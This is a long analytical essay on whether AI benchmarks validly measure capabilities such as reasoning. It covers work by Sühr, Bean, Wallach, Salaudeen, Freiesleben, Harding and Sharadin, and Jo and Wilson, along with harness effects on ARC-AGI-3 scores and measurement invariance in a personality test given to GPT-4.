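Sühr and colleagues show that descriptions of benchmarks became more ambitious over time. MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009, were presented as datasets or databases for assessing a program's accuracy. The 2018 paper on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, offered it as a way to evaluate how models perform on existing tasks. The 2020 MMLU paper went a little further and stated the aim of measuring the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text.

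By 2024, the paper introducing MMLU-Pro, an updated version of MMLU, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence". A year later, the BIG-Bench Extra Hard paper described that benchmark's predecessor as a benchmark of general reasoning. According to Sühr and colleagues, the people who built the earlier benchmarks had made no such claims.

MMLU's questions stayed the same when other researchers began to call it a test of intelligence, so under the causal definition it still measured whatever it had measured in 2020. Kane's approach requires separate evidence for the new interpretation, which MMLU's creators had no reason to collect because they weren't claiming that it tested intelligence.

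In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. They argued that no such benchmark is a valid measure of general progress. In a passage quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), they called this framing "ultimately dangerous and deceptive", partly because it hid the biases and subjective choices in the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka take them to mean that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task.

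The objection is strongest if "general ability" is just a summary of how a system does on many tasks, because a few thousand questions can't cover them all. It is weaker if a single attribute causes performance on all of them, because a test could then measure that attribute without sampling every task. Spearman thought that quite different puzzles could all measure the same general intelligence in this way. The force of the criticism therefore depends partly on whether general ability exists as a cause, which neither side had shown.

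### A review of 445 benchmarks

Raji also co-wrote *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of how researchers build benchmarks. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 for full review.

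The reviewers divided each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and recorded what its creators claimed about the results. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one. One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. A second expert sorted the answers into categories, and the first then checked them.

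The table lists some of the weaknesses the reviewers looked for and how many of the 445 benchmarks had each one. Several of the figures are 100 minus a published percentage.

| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the phenomenon | 21.8% |
| A definition that is contested | about 37% |
| Only artificial tasks, such as questions about invented conversations | 28.5% |
| Items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
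| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures the phenomenon | 46.6% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues counted evidence of validity generously. For example, they included papers that only suggested their design better captured users' intentions.

The percentages are approximate. Reviewers went through 46 of the papers twice, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean the same answer about 76% of the time. Errors of this size could hardly account for the finding that 84% of the papers lacked statistical tests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

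Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination (test items turning up in training data), compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

Developers can easily neglect details of a benchmark that affect what its scores measure. The American mathematics exam AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A developer who borrows these questions can't predict from the scores how a model will do with larger numbers. Other benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model can solve a problem and still lose marks for formatting. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting separately and allowing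 retries.

Bean and colleagues also apply the recommendations to GSM8K. Its creators wrote new problems, described the difficulty as a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would matter less. But they didn't analyse errors, and models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that anyone who interprets the scores as a measure of logical reasoning should explain the connection.

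Bean and colleagues do not say whether their recommendations require the phenomenon to exist. They define construct validity both as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure, which is close to Kelley's 1927 definition, and as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim, which is closer to Kane's. Their advice to measure only the phenomenon sounds causal, and they observe that how a model reaches an answer often matters as much as the answer. But a developer could follow all eight recommendations for a benchmark of "reasoning" without showing that reasoning is a real attribute of language models.

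That is a practical choice, but it causes difficulties for the 61.2% of benchmarks that define the phenomenon as a composite. One benchmark of "agentic capabilities", for example, combines recognising what the user wants with producing correctly structured output. The total score on such a benchmark may be a formative index, like socioeconomic status. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately, which gives more information whether or not the components have a common cause.

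### Defining a concept before testing for it

The high share of missing and contested definitions supports Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), who argued earlier the same year that AI researchers tend to jump from a vague idea straight to a test. Their paper, *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapts a framework from political science, where researchers face a similar problem when they measure democracy or ideology. The framework separates the background concept, with all its possible meanings, from the systematized concept, which is the explicit definition that an evaluator chooses. The evaluator then builds instruments to fit that definition and uses them to measure.

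One of their examples is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define such text by a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and ask annotators to count how often each pattern occurs in a model's output. An output with two comparisons to animals and one to a disease scores 3. An annotator who overlooks one of these has misapplied the definition. But if someone points out that the list contains no slurs, the definition itself may need to change. Members of the groups concerned can help discuss what the definition should include without knowing anything about the software.

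Mathematical reasoning is harder to define. The MATH paper describes it in terms of problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper focuses on what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues also cite a finding that scores on some mathematical benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should be irrelevant to reasoning.

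Their framework is more specific about existence than the others. It requires a definition to explain how the concept "either causes or is defined by" things people can observe, which is the distinction between reflective and formative models. The count of demeaning patterns is formative, because the patterns define the concept and nothing hidden has to produce them. An evaluator who instead defines mathematical reasoning as a cause of correct answers assumes that something exists that causes them.

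The framework therefore leaves the question open in general but requires the evaluator to answer it in each case. It offers less help in justifying the answer. Wallach and colleagues recommend seven kinds of evidence, including whether the measurements agree with other measures of the concept and whether they predict related events. An evaluator could collect all of it without learning whether changing the supposed capability would change the scores.

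### Following one claim about reasoning

Evaluators often have to use existing benchmarks. For these cases, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim that someone wants to make. One of its main examples is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. In 2024, Anthropic presented GPQA as a proxy for its model's graduate-level reasoning. A company might go further and claim that a high GPQA score shows general reasoning ability.

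The evaluator begins by asking what the claim is about. Salaudeen and colleagues call something that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on a set of questions, a criterion. General reasoning is a construct, so the company has measured one thing and made a claim about another. It needs evidence of five kinds, and Salaudeen and colleagues look for each in the paper that introduced GPQA:

- **Content.** Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, but the questions may leave out important topics.
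- **External validity.** The format resembles academic exams, but the paper doesn't compare the results with those of other science tests.
- **Criterion validity.** The experts' accuracy provides a standard for comparison, but there is no evidence that a model's score predicts how it will do later on other specialised assessments.
- **Construct validity.** The paper reports no correlations with other tests of reasoning, and a model might do well through knowledge of the subject or memorisation.
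- **Consequences.** People who believe the claim might replace workers with unsuitable software.

The company can't support its claim with this evidence, but it could still use the score to support a narrower claim, that the model answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences. The company measured this directly, so the evaluator can focus on whether the questions cover the subjects and whether the result holds in other settings.

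The company could also claim that GPQA scores predict results on PhD qualifying exams. It would need to show that models with higher GPQA scores do better on those exams, but it wouldn't need to decide whether both depend on "scientific reasoning". If it made a claim about performance that can't be compared with GPQA scores, as might be the case with medical diagnosis, it would have to argue that GPQA measures scientific reasoning and that scientific reasoning carries over to medicine. That would require something like Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, which Salaudeen and colleagues say is missing for AI.

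They know that Borsboom and colleagues disagree with their view of validity, but they consider their own more widely held. They also state that people can accept it whether they regard constructs as conventions that help researchers agree on terms or as real properties of AI systems, so they deliberately leave open whether constructs exist.

The two groups may need different evidence, though. If GPQA scores correlated strongly with scores on other reasoning tests, someone who regards "reasoning" as a convenient label would have good grounds for applying it to all of them. A realist would still have to ask what produces the correlation. The cause could be a common ability, several abilities that improve together, or the size of the models, as Kearns suspects.

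### More conditions for bigger conclusions

Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose paper *Philosophy of Science* accepted in 2026, work out in more detail what an evaluator has to assume. They adapt Kane's chain of inferences to machine learning. The simplest inference is from a model's error on a test to its error on new data of the same kind. On a test with *n* items, the observed error is

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *ℓ*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

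where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's answer to item *i* and *yᵢ* is the correct answer. In the simplest case, *ℓ* is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The expected error is the average of *ℓ* over the whole population of items from which the test came:

*R*(*f*) = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

If a model gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong, its observed error is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The observed error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough. Training the model on the test items would break the first condition.

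The expected error resembles the true score in classical test theory. Both are averages over possible results, so there is little reason to doubt that they exist, and nobody has to suppose that they cause anything. Researchers need further conditions when they want to conclude more:

| Conclusion | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on other benchmarks for the same task | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
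| The model is good at the task in general | The problem captures the essentials of the task, the data represent it well, and the metric reflects success |
| No model could do much better | Researchers have tried varied models on enough data, and have recorded the relevant information |
| People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule serves its purpose, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

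ImageNet illustrates these conditions for an ordinary prediction task. Between 2010 and 2015, the error rate in its yearly competition fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many people took this as progress in image classification generally. When other researchers collected new photographs in the same way, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings were also almost the same on several other collections of images.

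The metric was less satisfactory, because a program could make five guesses about each photograph and got full credit if one of them matched the label. A program that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would be marked correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be wrong.

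They could reach this conclusion because it is fairly clear what image classification is. Researchers know what another test of it would look like, so they can collect new photographs and compare the results. It is much less clear what would count as another test of theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people believe and want. A model might correctly answer questions about a character's false beliefs but fail to notice that the user has misunderstood something, and whether this failure counts against its theory of mind depends on what theory of mind is.

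For latent capabilities such as this, Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore add Kane's requirements for theoretical constructs, which are a tested theory of the capability and items that represent the behaviour the theory connects with it. These requirements have proved hard to meet even for human abilities, and it isn't clear whether the inner workings of language models are comparable to human thought.

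Freiesleben and Zezulka set aside the question of whether capabilities exist. Like Hood, they regard the two accounts of validity as complementary, and they follow Kane's because they want to know how to justify a conclusion. (Freiesleben rejected the causal view of capabilities in 2026.) But the question matters again when someone wants to conclude that a model has a theory of mind. Freiesleben and Zezulka require the score and the assumptions together to imply the conclusion. Unless "theory of mind" is only a name for a pattern of answers, the assumptions must then state or imply that such a capability exists.

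### What evaluators gain by leaving existence open

Evaluators have good practical reasons to proceed without first settling whether language models really reason. The EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator for deciding which models pose systemic risks, and regulators can't wait for a theory of machine reasoning. Evaluators can still check whether a benchmark is contaminated, whether its items cover the relevant tasks and whether its scores predict anything that matters. People who disagree about whether models really reason can agree on most of these checks, and can agree to replace "this model can reason" with a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

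It is less clear what evaluators should conclude when two careful tests rank two models differently. Suppose model A solves 95% of a set of school problems and 10% of a set of research problems, while model B solves 85% and 30%. Both sets come with a clear definition of mathematical reasoning, and neither is contaminated. If mathematical reasoning is a single attribute, one model may have more of it, but something else must be affecting at least one set of scores, and the evaluator should look for that cause. If "mathematical reasoning" refers to several skills, there may be nothing to correct, and she can use the set closer to the work she needs done.

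Under the frameworks, she would state her definition and investigate the disagreement, but they don't identify which of these situations she is in. More correlations might help a little. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to fifty-six benchmarks. This kind of analysis can show which scores are correlated, but not why.

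## Whether an AI capability exists to be measured: arguments of 2024 to 2026

Some researchers do not want to leave open whether capabilities exist. Sühr and colleagues adopt the causal definition of validity in a paper that first appeared in 2025 and that they revised in May 2026. They use the robot arm with a heart-rate monitor to illustrate what they call an ontological error, a mistake about what exists.

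It is an error to give a language model a test that psychologists calibrated on people and treat the score as a measurement of the same human trait without checking that the test works the same way on language models. The questions might relate to the trait differently in language models, as Sühr and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4 a personality test. Or the trait itself might not apply to language models, because psychologists based their model of personality on how people think, feel and behave, and people have bodies and live among other people.

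A pulse monitor on a robot arm could display a plausible number. If a motor in the arm vibrated seventy times a minute, the monitor might show 70 because it was detecting the vibration, which is real but isn't a pulse.

The comparison is slightly misleading, though, because we know that a robot arm has no heart but don't know that a language model lacks reasoning ability. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. Researchers can only check whether the theory behind a test explains models' answers as well as it explains people's. If it doesn't, the test may be flawed, the trait may work differently in models, or models may not have it.

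A person who takes a language model's high IQ score as proof of human-like intelligence has gone beyond the evidence, but the model may still have that intelligence. The definition of validity that Sühr and colleagues adopt also allows for this. Under it, an IQ test could be valid for language models today, before anyone has validated it, if the models have the attribute it is meant to measure and differences in that attribute cause differences in their scores.

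### How psychologists came to accept working memory

Researchers can establish that an attribute exists without seeing it, and Sühr and colleagues give working memory as an example. Short-term memory holds a telephone number for a few seconds. Working memory also processes what it holds, as when a person adds 47 and 38 in their head.

From 1974, cognitive scientists proposed that people have both short-term memory and working memory, at first for mainly theoretical reasons. Working memory might have been a part of short-term memory, the same thing under another name, or nothing at all. Psychologists tested these possibilities for decades. Sühr and colleagues cite, among others, a 1985 study of whether the two are independent as children develop and a 1999 study that represented them as latent variables. The evidence increasingly indicated that they are connected but distinct, though no single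 paper settled the matter.

The psychologists had an advantage because they began with a theory of what working memory does, so the rival theories made different predictions. For example, if the two kinds of memory were one, a child who improved at one should also have improved at the other. Someone who says that a language model has "general reasoning ability" often hasn't said what the ability does, apart from producing good scores.

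Even a well-established attribute might not cause the scores on a particular test, so the second condition of the definition needs its own evidence. AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to collect it. They can change a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data or its prompt, and see whether the scores change as the theory predicts. The model also doesn't remember the previous test, unless someone includes it in the prompt.

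### Freiesleben's case for nomological networks

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks that the causal view demands too much of AI researchers (*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, 2026). Reasoning in people is at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He also thinks that inferring an attribute from behaviour takes particularly strong evidence, which defenders of the causal view have to provide. He considers three replies they could make.

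Supporters of the causal view could look for capabilities inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which of a model's internal components produce which behaviour. Freiesleben accepts that their results partially support the causal view but finds them fragmentary. Researchers have mainly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition, which one team found that language models do by a kind of trigonometry. He would want equally robust connections between internal structures and complex capabilities such as reasoning before accepting the realist interpretation.

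Defenders could instead accept that language models have no such attributes, stop talking about measuring their capabilities, and reserve the word for humans. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive. People talk about what language models can do because it helps them describe and predict the models' behaviour, and it helps whether or not the capabilities are real attributes.

The researchers could instead say that a capability is simply the corresponding behaviour. Behaviour exists, but Freiesleben objects that one behaviour generally doesn't cause another. A model's answers to questions about other people's beliefs may correlate with its answers to logic puzzles without causing them. If there are no causal links, the arrows in the researchers' diagrams would show only which scores help predict which others, and the causal account would be much the same as Cronbach and Meehl's.

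He therefore recommends Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. For reasoning, he would begin with a network from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three levels. Narrow tasks such as continuing a number series are at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top.

An evaluator would first write benchmarks for each reasoning task and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree. She would then combine the results into a weighted average and compare it with other scores across many models. The average should correlate with working memory scores and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence scores. If it fits this network of expected relations, the combined benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

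If benchmark results don't fit the relations predicted by a theoretical network, either the benchmarks or the network may be at fault, and the data alone can't settle which. Some studies suggest that language models do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which a theory of human cognition wouldn't predict. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. He adds that researchers who use different theoretical networks already mean different things by "reasoning".

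Borsboom had objected that psychologists' networks are too vague to pick out any particular attribute. Freiesleben replies that AI researchers can build much richer networks, because it's easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same models but hard to test the same people on dozens of constructs. Borsboom also objected that correlations are not enough. Freiesleben answers that if real causes exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so a capability has to show such correlations anyway. If there are no such causes, the correlations still partly justify describing language models in terms borrowed from human psychology.

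### Where a defender of the causal view could disagree

Much of this debate concerns how hard it is to find out whether a capability exists, and Borsboom's 2009 answer to Kane also applies here. It may be very hard to show that a language model has a capacity for reasoning, but that doesn't make the causal definition of validity wrong.

Giving up capability talk also seems less restrictive than Freiesleben suggests. Borsboom accepted the use of composite scores for prediction but declined to call them measurements. He could consistently say that a model can fill in tax forms, and that its benchmark score predicts how well it will do so, while denying that the score measures an attribute called reasoning.

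He also doesn't need to identify capabilities with behaviour. The causal definition requires that something cause the answers, not that one set of answers cause another. In the same way, temperature affects the readings of two thermometers on the same wall, though neither thermometer affects the other.

Richer networks could rule out some explanations, but they might not rule out the most likely ones. If larger models do better at nearly everything, an evaluator could add fifty more benchmarks and find that model size still explains most of the correlations. A real capability also doesn't always produce the expected correlations. If an evaluator tests only models that reason about equally well, their reasoning scores may not correlate with working memory even if both capabilities are real, just as the readings of thermometers in equally warm rooms are uncorrelated.

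Freiesleben has a stronger point when he asks what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning. His opponents can't answer by distinguishing truth from evidence, because they have to say what would make it true that a model possesses reasoning.

### What it means to say that a model can do something

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed an answer in 2024. They imagine a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might get one vase right by luck, or get one wrong because the room is too dark. Even a long run of correct answers might mislead us, because he might have seen these vases before and remembered which were genuine, or he might be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most damaged.

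On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. The conditions include the prompt and the software around the model. Producing output that is best explained this way corresponds roughly to "trying" in people, although Harding and Sharadin don't claim that models really try to do anything.

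Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but presumably the model hasn't added anything. An evaluator can check by changing the 23 to 24. A model that was adding would now give 58, but this one will still give 57. She can also reword the question as "the sum of 23 and 34", which shouldn't change the answer if the model is adding. If the user had instead told the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, the rewording probably would change the answer.

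The evaluator discards the answers that fail such checks and counts how many of the rest are correct. For example, if 800 of a model's 1,000 answers to addition problems pass and 780 of those are correct, the model succeeds 97.5% of the time when it is "trying". If only 20 passed, the evaluator would have much less reason to say that the model can add.

Harding and Sharadin's account explains why memorised answers and lucky shortcuts don't count, which is one of the main purposes of the causal definition. But its checks examine only outputs, so they can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. One model might understand a story while another tracks which words go together so well that no question reveals the difference. Harding and Sharadin think researchers may need to look inside the model in such cases.

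### Five theories of capability

Evaluators who haven't chosen a theory of capability may have assumed one without noticing. In the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, first released in 2025, Jo and Wilson (2026) describe five theories from the study of human abilities and ask evaluators to state which one they are using.

| Theory | What it takes capability to be |
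|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score over the questions |
| Item response theory | A latent ability that makes correct answers more likely |
| Cognitive diagnosis | A set of separate skills, each of which a model has or lacks |
| Bayesian skill networks | A set of skills, some of which depend on others |
| Response-time models | Speed or effort, usually together with ability |

Most benchmarks report an average and so assume the first theory. Under item response theory, two models with the same average can have different abilities. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is

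1 / (1 + e^(−(*aθ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In a test of four questions, *b* is 0 for all of them, *a* is 2 for two of them and *a* is 1 for the other two. Model A answers only the first pair correctly, and model B answers only the second pair correctly. Both score 50%, but the ability that best fits A's answers is about 0.42, and the ability that best fits B's is about −0.42.

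Jo and Wilson found differences of this kind when they tested seven open-source models on eight tasks. They also estimated the models' social reasoning from the same answers under two theories. Under the first, only a lack of social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The second included world knowledge as a separate skill that could explain some of the errors, and the resulting estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

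They don't think any of the theories is simply the best. They ask evaluators to publish an Evaluation Card that states what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks relate to skills, which sources of variation they allowed for, and whether the results hold under other theories. Anyone could follow this advice, but a realist would want to go further, because if social reasoning is a real attribute and the two estimates of it differ, they can't both be right. If it is only a convenient summary, the evaluator can use whichever theory suits her purpose.

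### A disposition to succeed

People who say that a capability exists might mean at least three things. For addition, they might mean that the model is disposed to give correct sums, that some state or process inside it computes them, or that models differ along a dimension called addition ability.

AI researchers often use "capability" to mean something like a disposition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines reliable capability by a threshold on the model's probability of solving a problem, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. Capabilities clearly exist under definitions like these, since a model that gives the correct sum 95% of the time has a disposition to do so.

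It is less clear that such a disposition can cause anything. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. "The model gave the correct sum because it is disposed to give correct sums" seems equally circular. If a model has a 0.9 probability of answering each question correctly, its expected score on 100 questions is 90, but neither number can cause the other because both describe the same tendency.

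The explanation has some content, since it implies that the model didn't just guess and would probably do well on other sums. This makes the disposition useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the disposition is a cause.

The usual reply is that a disposition has a basis, which causes the behavior. A fragile glass breaks because of its molecular structure, and opium makes people sleepy because of how morphine acts on the brain. A language model gives correct sums because of its parameters and the calculations it does with them. If "the capability for addition" refers to this basis, the explanation is no longer circular. We can refer to a basis before we know what it is, as people did when they explained thermometer readings by temperature long before the kinetic theory of heat.

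This reply works well for a single model but less well for comparing several, because models with the same disposition may have different bases for it. Suppose model A has memorised the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and model B adds digit by digit and carries. Both get every two-digit sum right. Harding and Sharadin would probably say that both can add two-digit numbers, since they think someone who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly count as able to detect forgeries. But because A recalls its answers and B calculates them, A might get almost no three-digit sums right while B gets 97% right.

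An evaluator could decide that "the capability for addition" refers only to the carrying procedure. The capability would then be a plausible cause of model B's answers, but the two-digit test couldn't distinguish B from model A, which lacks the capability. If she decides instead that the phrase refers to whatever produces correct two-digit sums, both models have the capability, but the phrase no longer refers to a single cause.

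### An internal process or a dimension

A process inside the model could straightforwardly cause its test scores. If researchers found the process that carries digits in addition, they could switch it off and see whether the model got worse at adding. It is unclear whether broader capabilities have such a process. "Reasoning" might be one process, many processes with little in common, or a different set of processes in every model.

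The attribute also doesn't have to be a quantity. On the balance-scale task, it was the rule a child used. A test of addition could likewise validly measure which procedure a model uses, as long as it included sums on which the procedures give different answers. Identifying the procedure might be a more realistic aim for evaluators than measuring ability on a single scale, at least for simple tasks.

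A dimension, such as the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in the scores of 591 models, describes differences among the models in a group. If 590 of those models disappeared, the factor would have no differences to describe, but the remaining model would answer exactly as before. So the dimension doesn't cause any one model's answers.

A difference between two models' positions might still cause a difference between their scores, which is the kind of claim Borsboom thought defensible for people. To illustrate what that difference might be, Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called "IntelliBench", whose creators claim that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The benchmarks may well measure something in common, but it might just be the amount of computation used to train the models.

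Training computation meets the causal conditions quite well. It exists, it comes before the scores, and developers can increase it and see whether the scores rise. A benchmark could therefore be a valid, if indirect, test of it. Sühr and colleagues consider defining machine intelligence as training computation, but think this could be highly misleading, because people expect "intelligence" to mean roughly what it means in humans.

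### What has the capability

A capability also has to belong to something, and with AI systems it isn't always clear what. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each turn of the game and passes on its moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

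With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. A chess player would face a similar difference if she either forgot the whole game after every move and had only her notebook, or simply remembered the game. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

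| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 percentage points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. On 28 October 2026, the news site EconoTimes still reported the same two headline scores.

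OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the 99.9% to the model without mentioning the harness in the same sentence. Harding and Sharadin's account partly supports this. They identify a language model with the function its parameters compute and treat the surrounding software as part of the test conditions. On their account, a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds in some set of conditions. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence of what Astra can do, and the 62.7% shows how well it does when it loses most of its earlier reasoning.

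This interpretation assumes that the harness doesn't solve the games itself. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had proposed a rule for which harnesses to allow in an earlier dispute about another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings available to all users of the company's programming interface.

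Alternatively, the capability might belong to the model and harness together. There would then be two systems with two levels of capability, and both scores could be accurate. Harding and Sharadin also allow for this possibility, since they think particularly complex software around a model can amount to a new model.

The choice affects what counts as an error. If the capability belongs to Astra alone, the model has a single level of it, and something else must account for the gap of about 36 points at maximum effort. Jo and Wilson include such influences in a more realistic version of classical test theory:

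*φᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *s*(*xᵢ*) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + *εᵢ*

Here *φᵢ* is the observed score on item *i* and *θᵢ* is the model's capability on it. The next three terms are the effects of the item's wording, the model's settings and the context, and *εᵢ* is random error. The harness would be part of the context. But its effect on Astra grows to about 60 points at medium effort, so an evaluator couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. The gap may grow partly because scores in the adapter are already close to 100% and can't rise much further.

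A harness can also change which model scores higher. In the earlier dispute, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations and reported 38.3%. Because OpenAI ran that test itself, the scores may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize chose a generic harness to make models' weaknesses more visible and comparisons fairer, whereas commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model.

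Sühr and colleagues see no consensus on what evaluators should count as the test-taker. Most evaluators treat each model as an individual, but some treat it as a population because its answers change with the persona a prompt assigns it. Sühr and colleagues ask researchers to define the test-taker and justify their choice. For ARC-AGI-3, a reasonable choice depends on what someone wants to know. A company that plans to use Astra with its reasoning preserved would learn more from the 99.9% score, while one whose software discards the reasoning after each step should expect something closer to 62.7%.

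## Whether capability differences produce score differences: studies of 2023 to 2026

Even if reasoning ability exists in language models, a benchmark measures it only if differences in reasoning ability cause differences in scores. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing existing scores, much as psychologists do. They have found that scores seem to depend on several things besides the intended capability. But comparisons alone can't show how scores would change if a model became better at reasoning and nothing else changed.

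### One personality item, for people and for GPT-4

A test can work for one group of test-takers and fail for another. Sühr and colleagues give an example from a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, which describes personality on five dimensions. One item asks people how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and much smaller loadings on the other dimensions. Sühr and colleagues then had a 2023 version of GPT-4 complete the questionnaire 100 times and recalculated the loadings.

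| Dimension | 470 people | 100 runs of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in people's answers (0.60²) but about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's (0.25²). GPT-4's answers were related about as closely to neuroticism as to open-mindedness.

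The comparison is a check on measurement invariance, here between people and a language model. In symbols, the condition is

*F*(*x* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*x* | *ξ*)

where *F* is the distribution of the answers *x*, *ξ* is the level of the attribute and *g* is the group. If we already know how open-minded a test-taker is, finding out whether it is a person or a language model should not change our prediction of its answer.

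Without invariance, equal scores can reflect different levels of a trait. Suppose a person of average open-mindedness answers 3 on a five-point scale, while an equally open-minded model answers 4. Suppose also that each extra standard deviation of open-mindedness adds half a point for both people and models. If we ignore random error, a person who answers 4 is two standard deviations more open-minded than a model that answers 4.

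Human-like average scores on a personality questionnaire are weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality. In one sample, people's average scores on the five dimensions ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Such questionnaires contain reversed items, on which agreement lowers the score. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers "agree a little" to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, so its average is 3, which is within the human range.

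The low loading for GPT-4 doesn't prove that the item works differently, though, because a standardized loading also depends on how much the test-takers differ. If GPT-4's open-mindedness varied about a third as much from run to run as people's varies from person to person, an item that worked identically for both would have a loading of 0.60 in people and only

0.60 × 0.34 / √(0.60² × 0.34² + 0.64) ≈ 0.25

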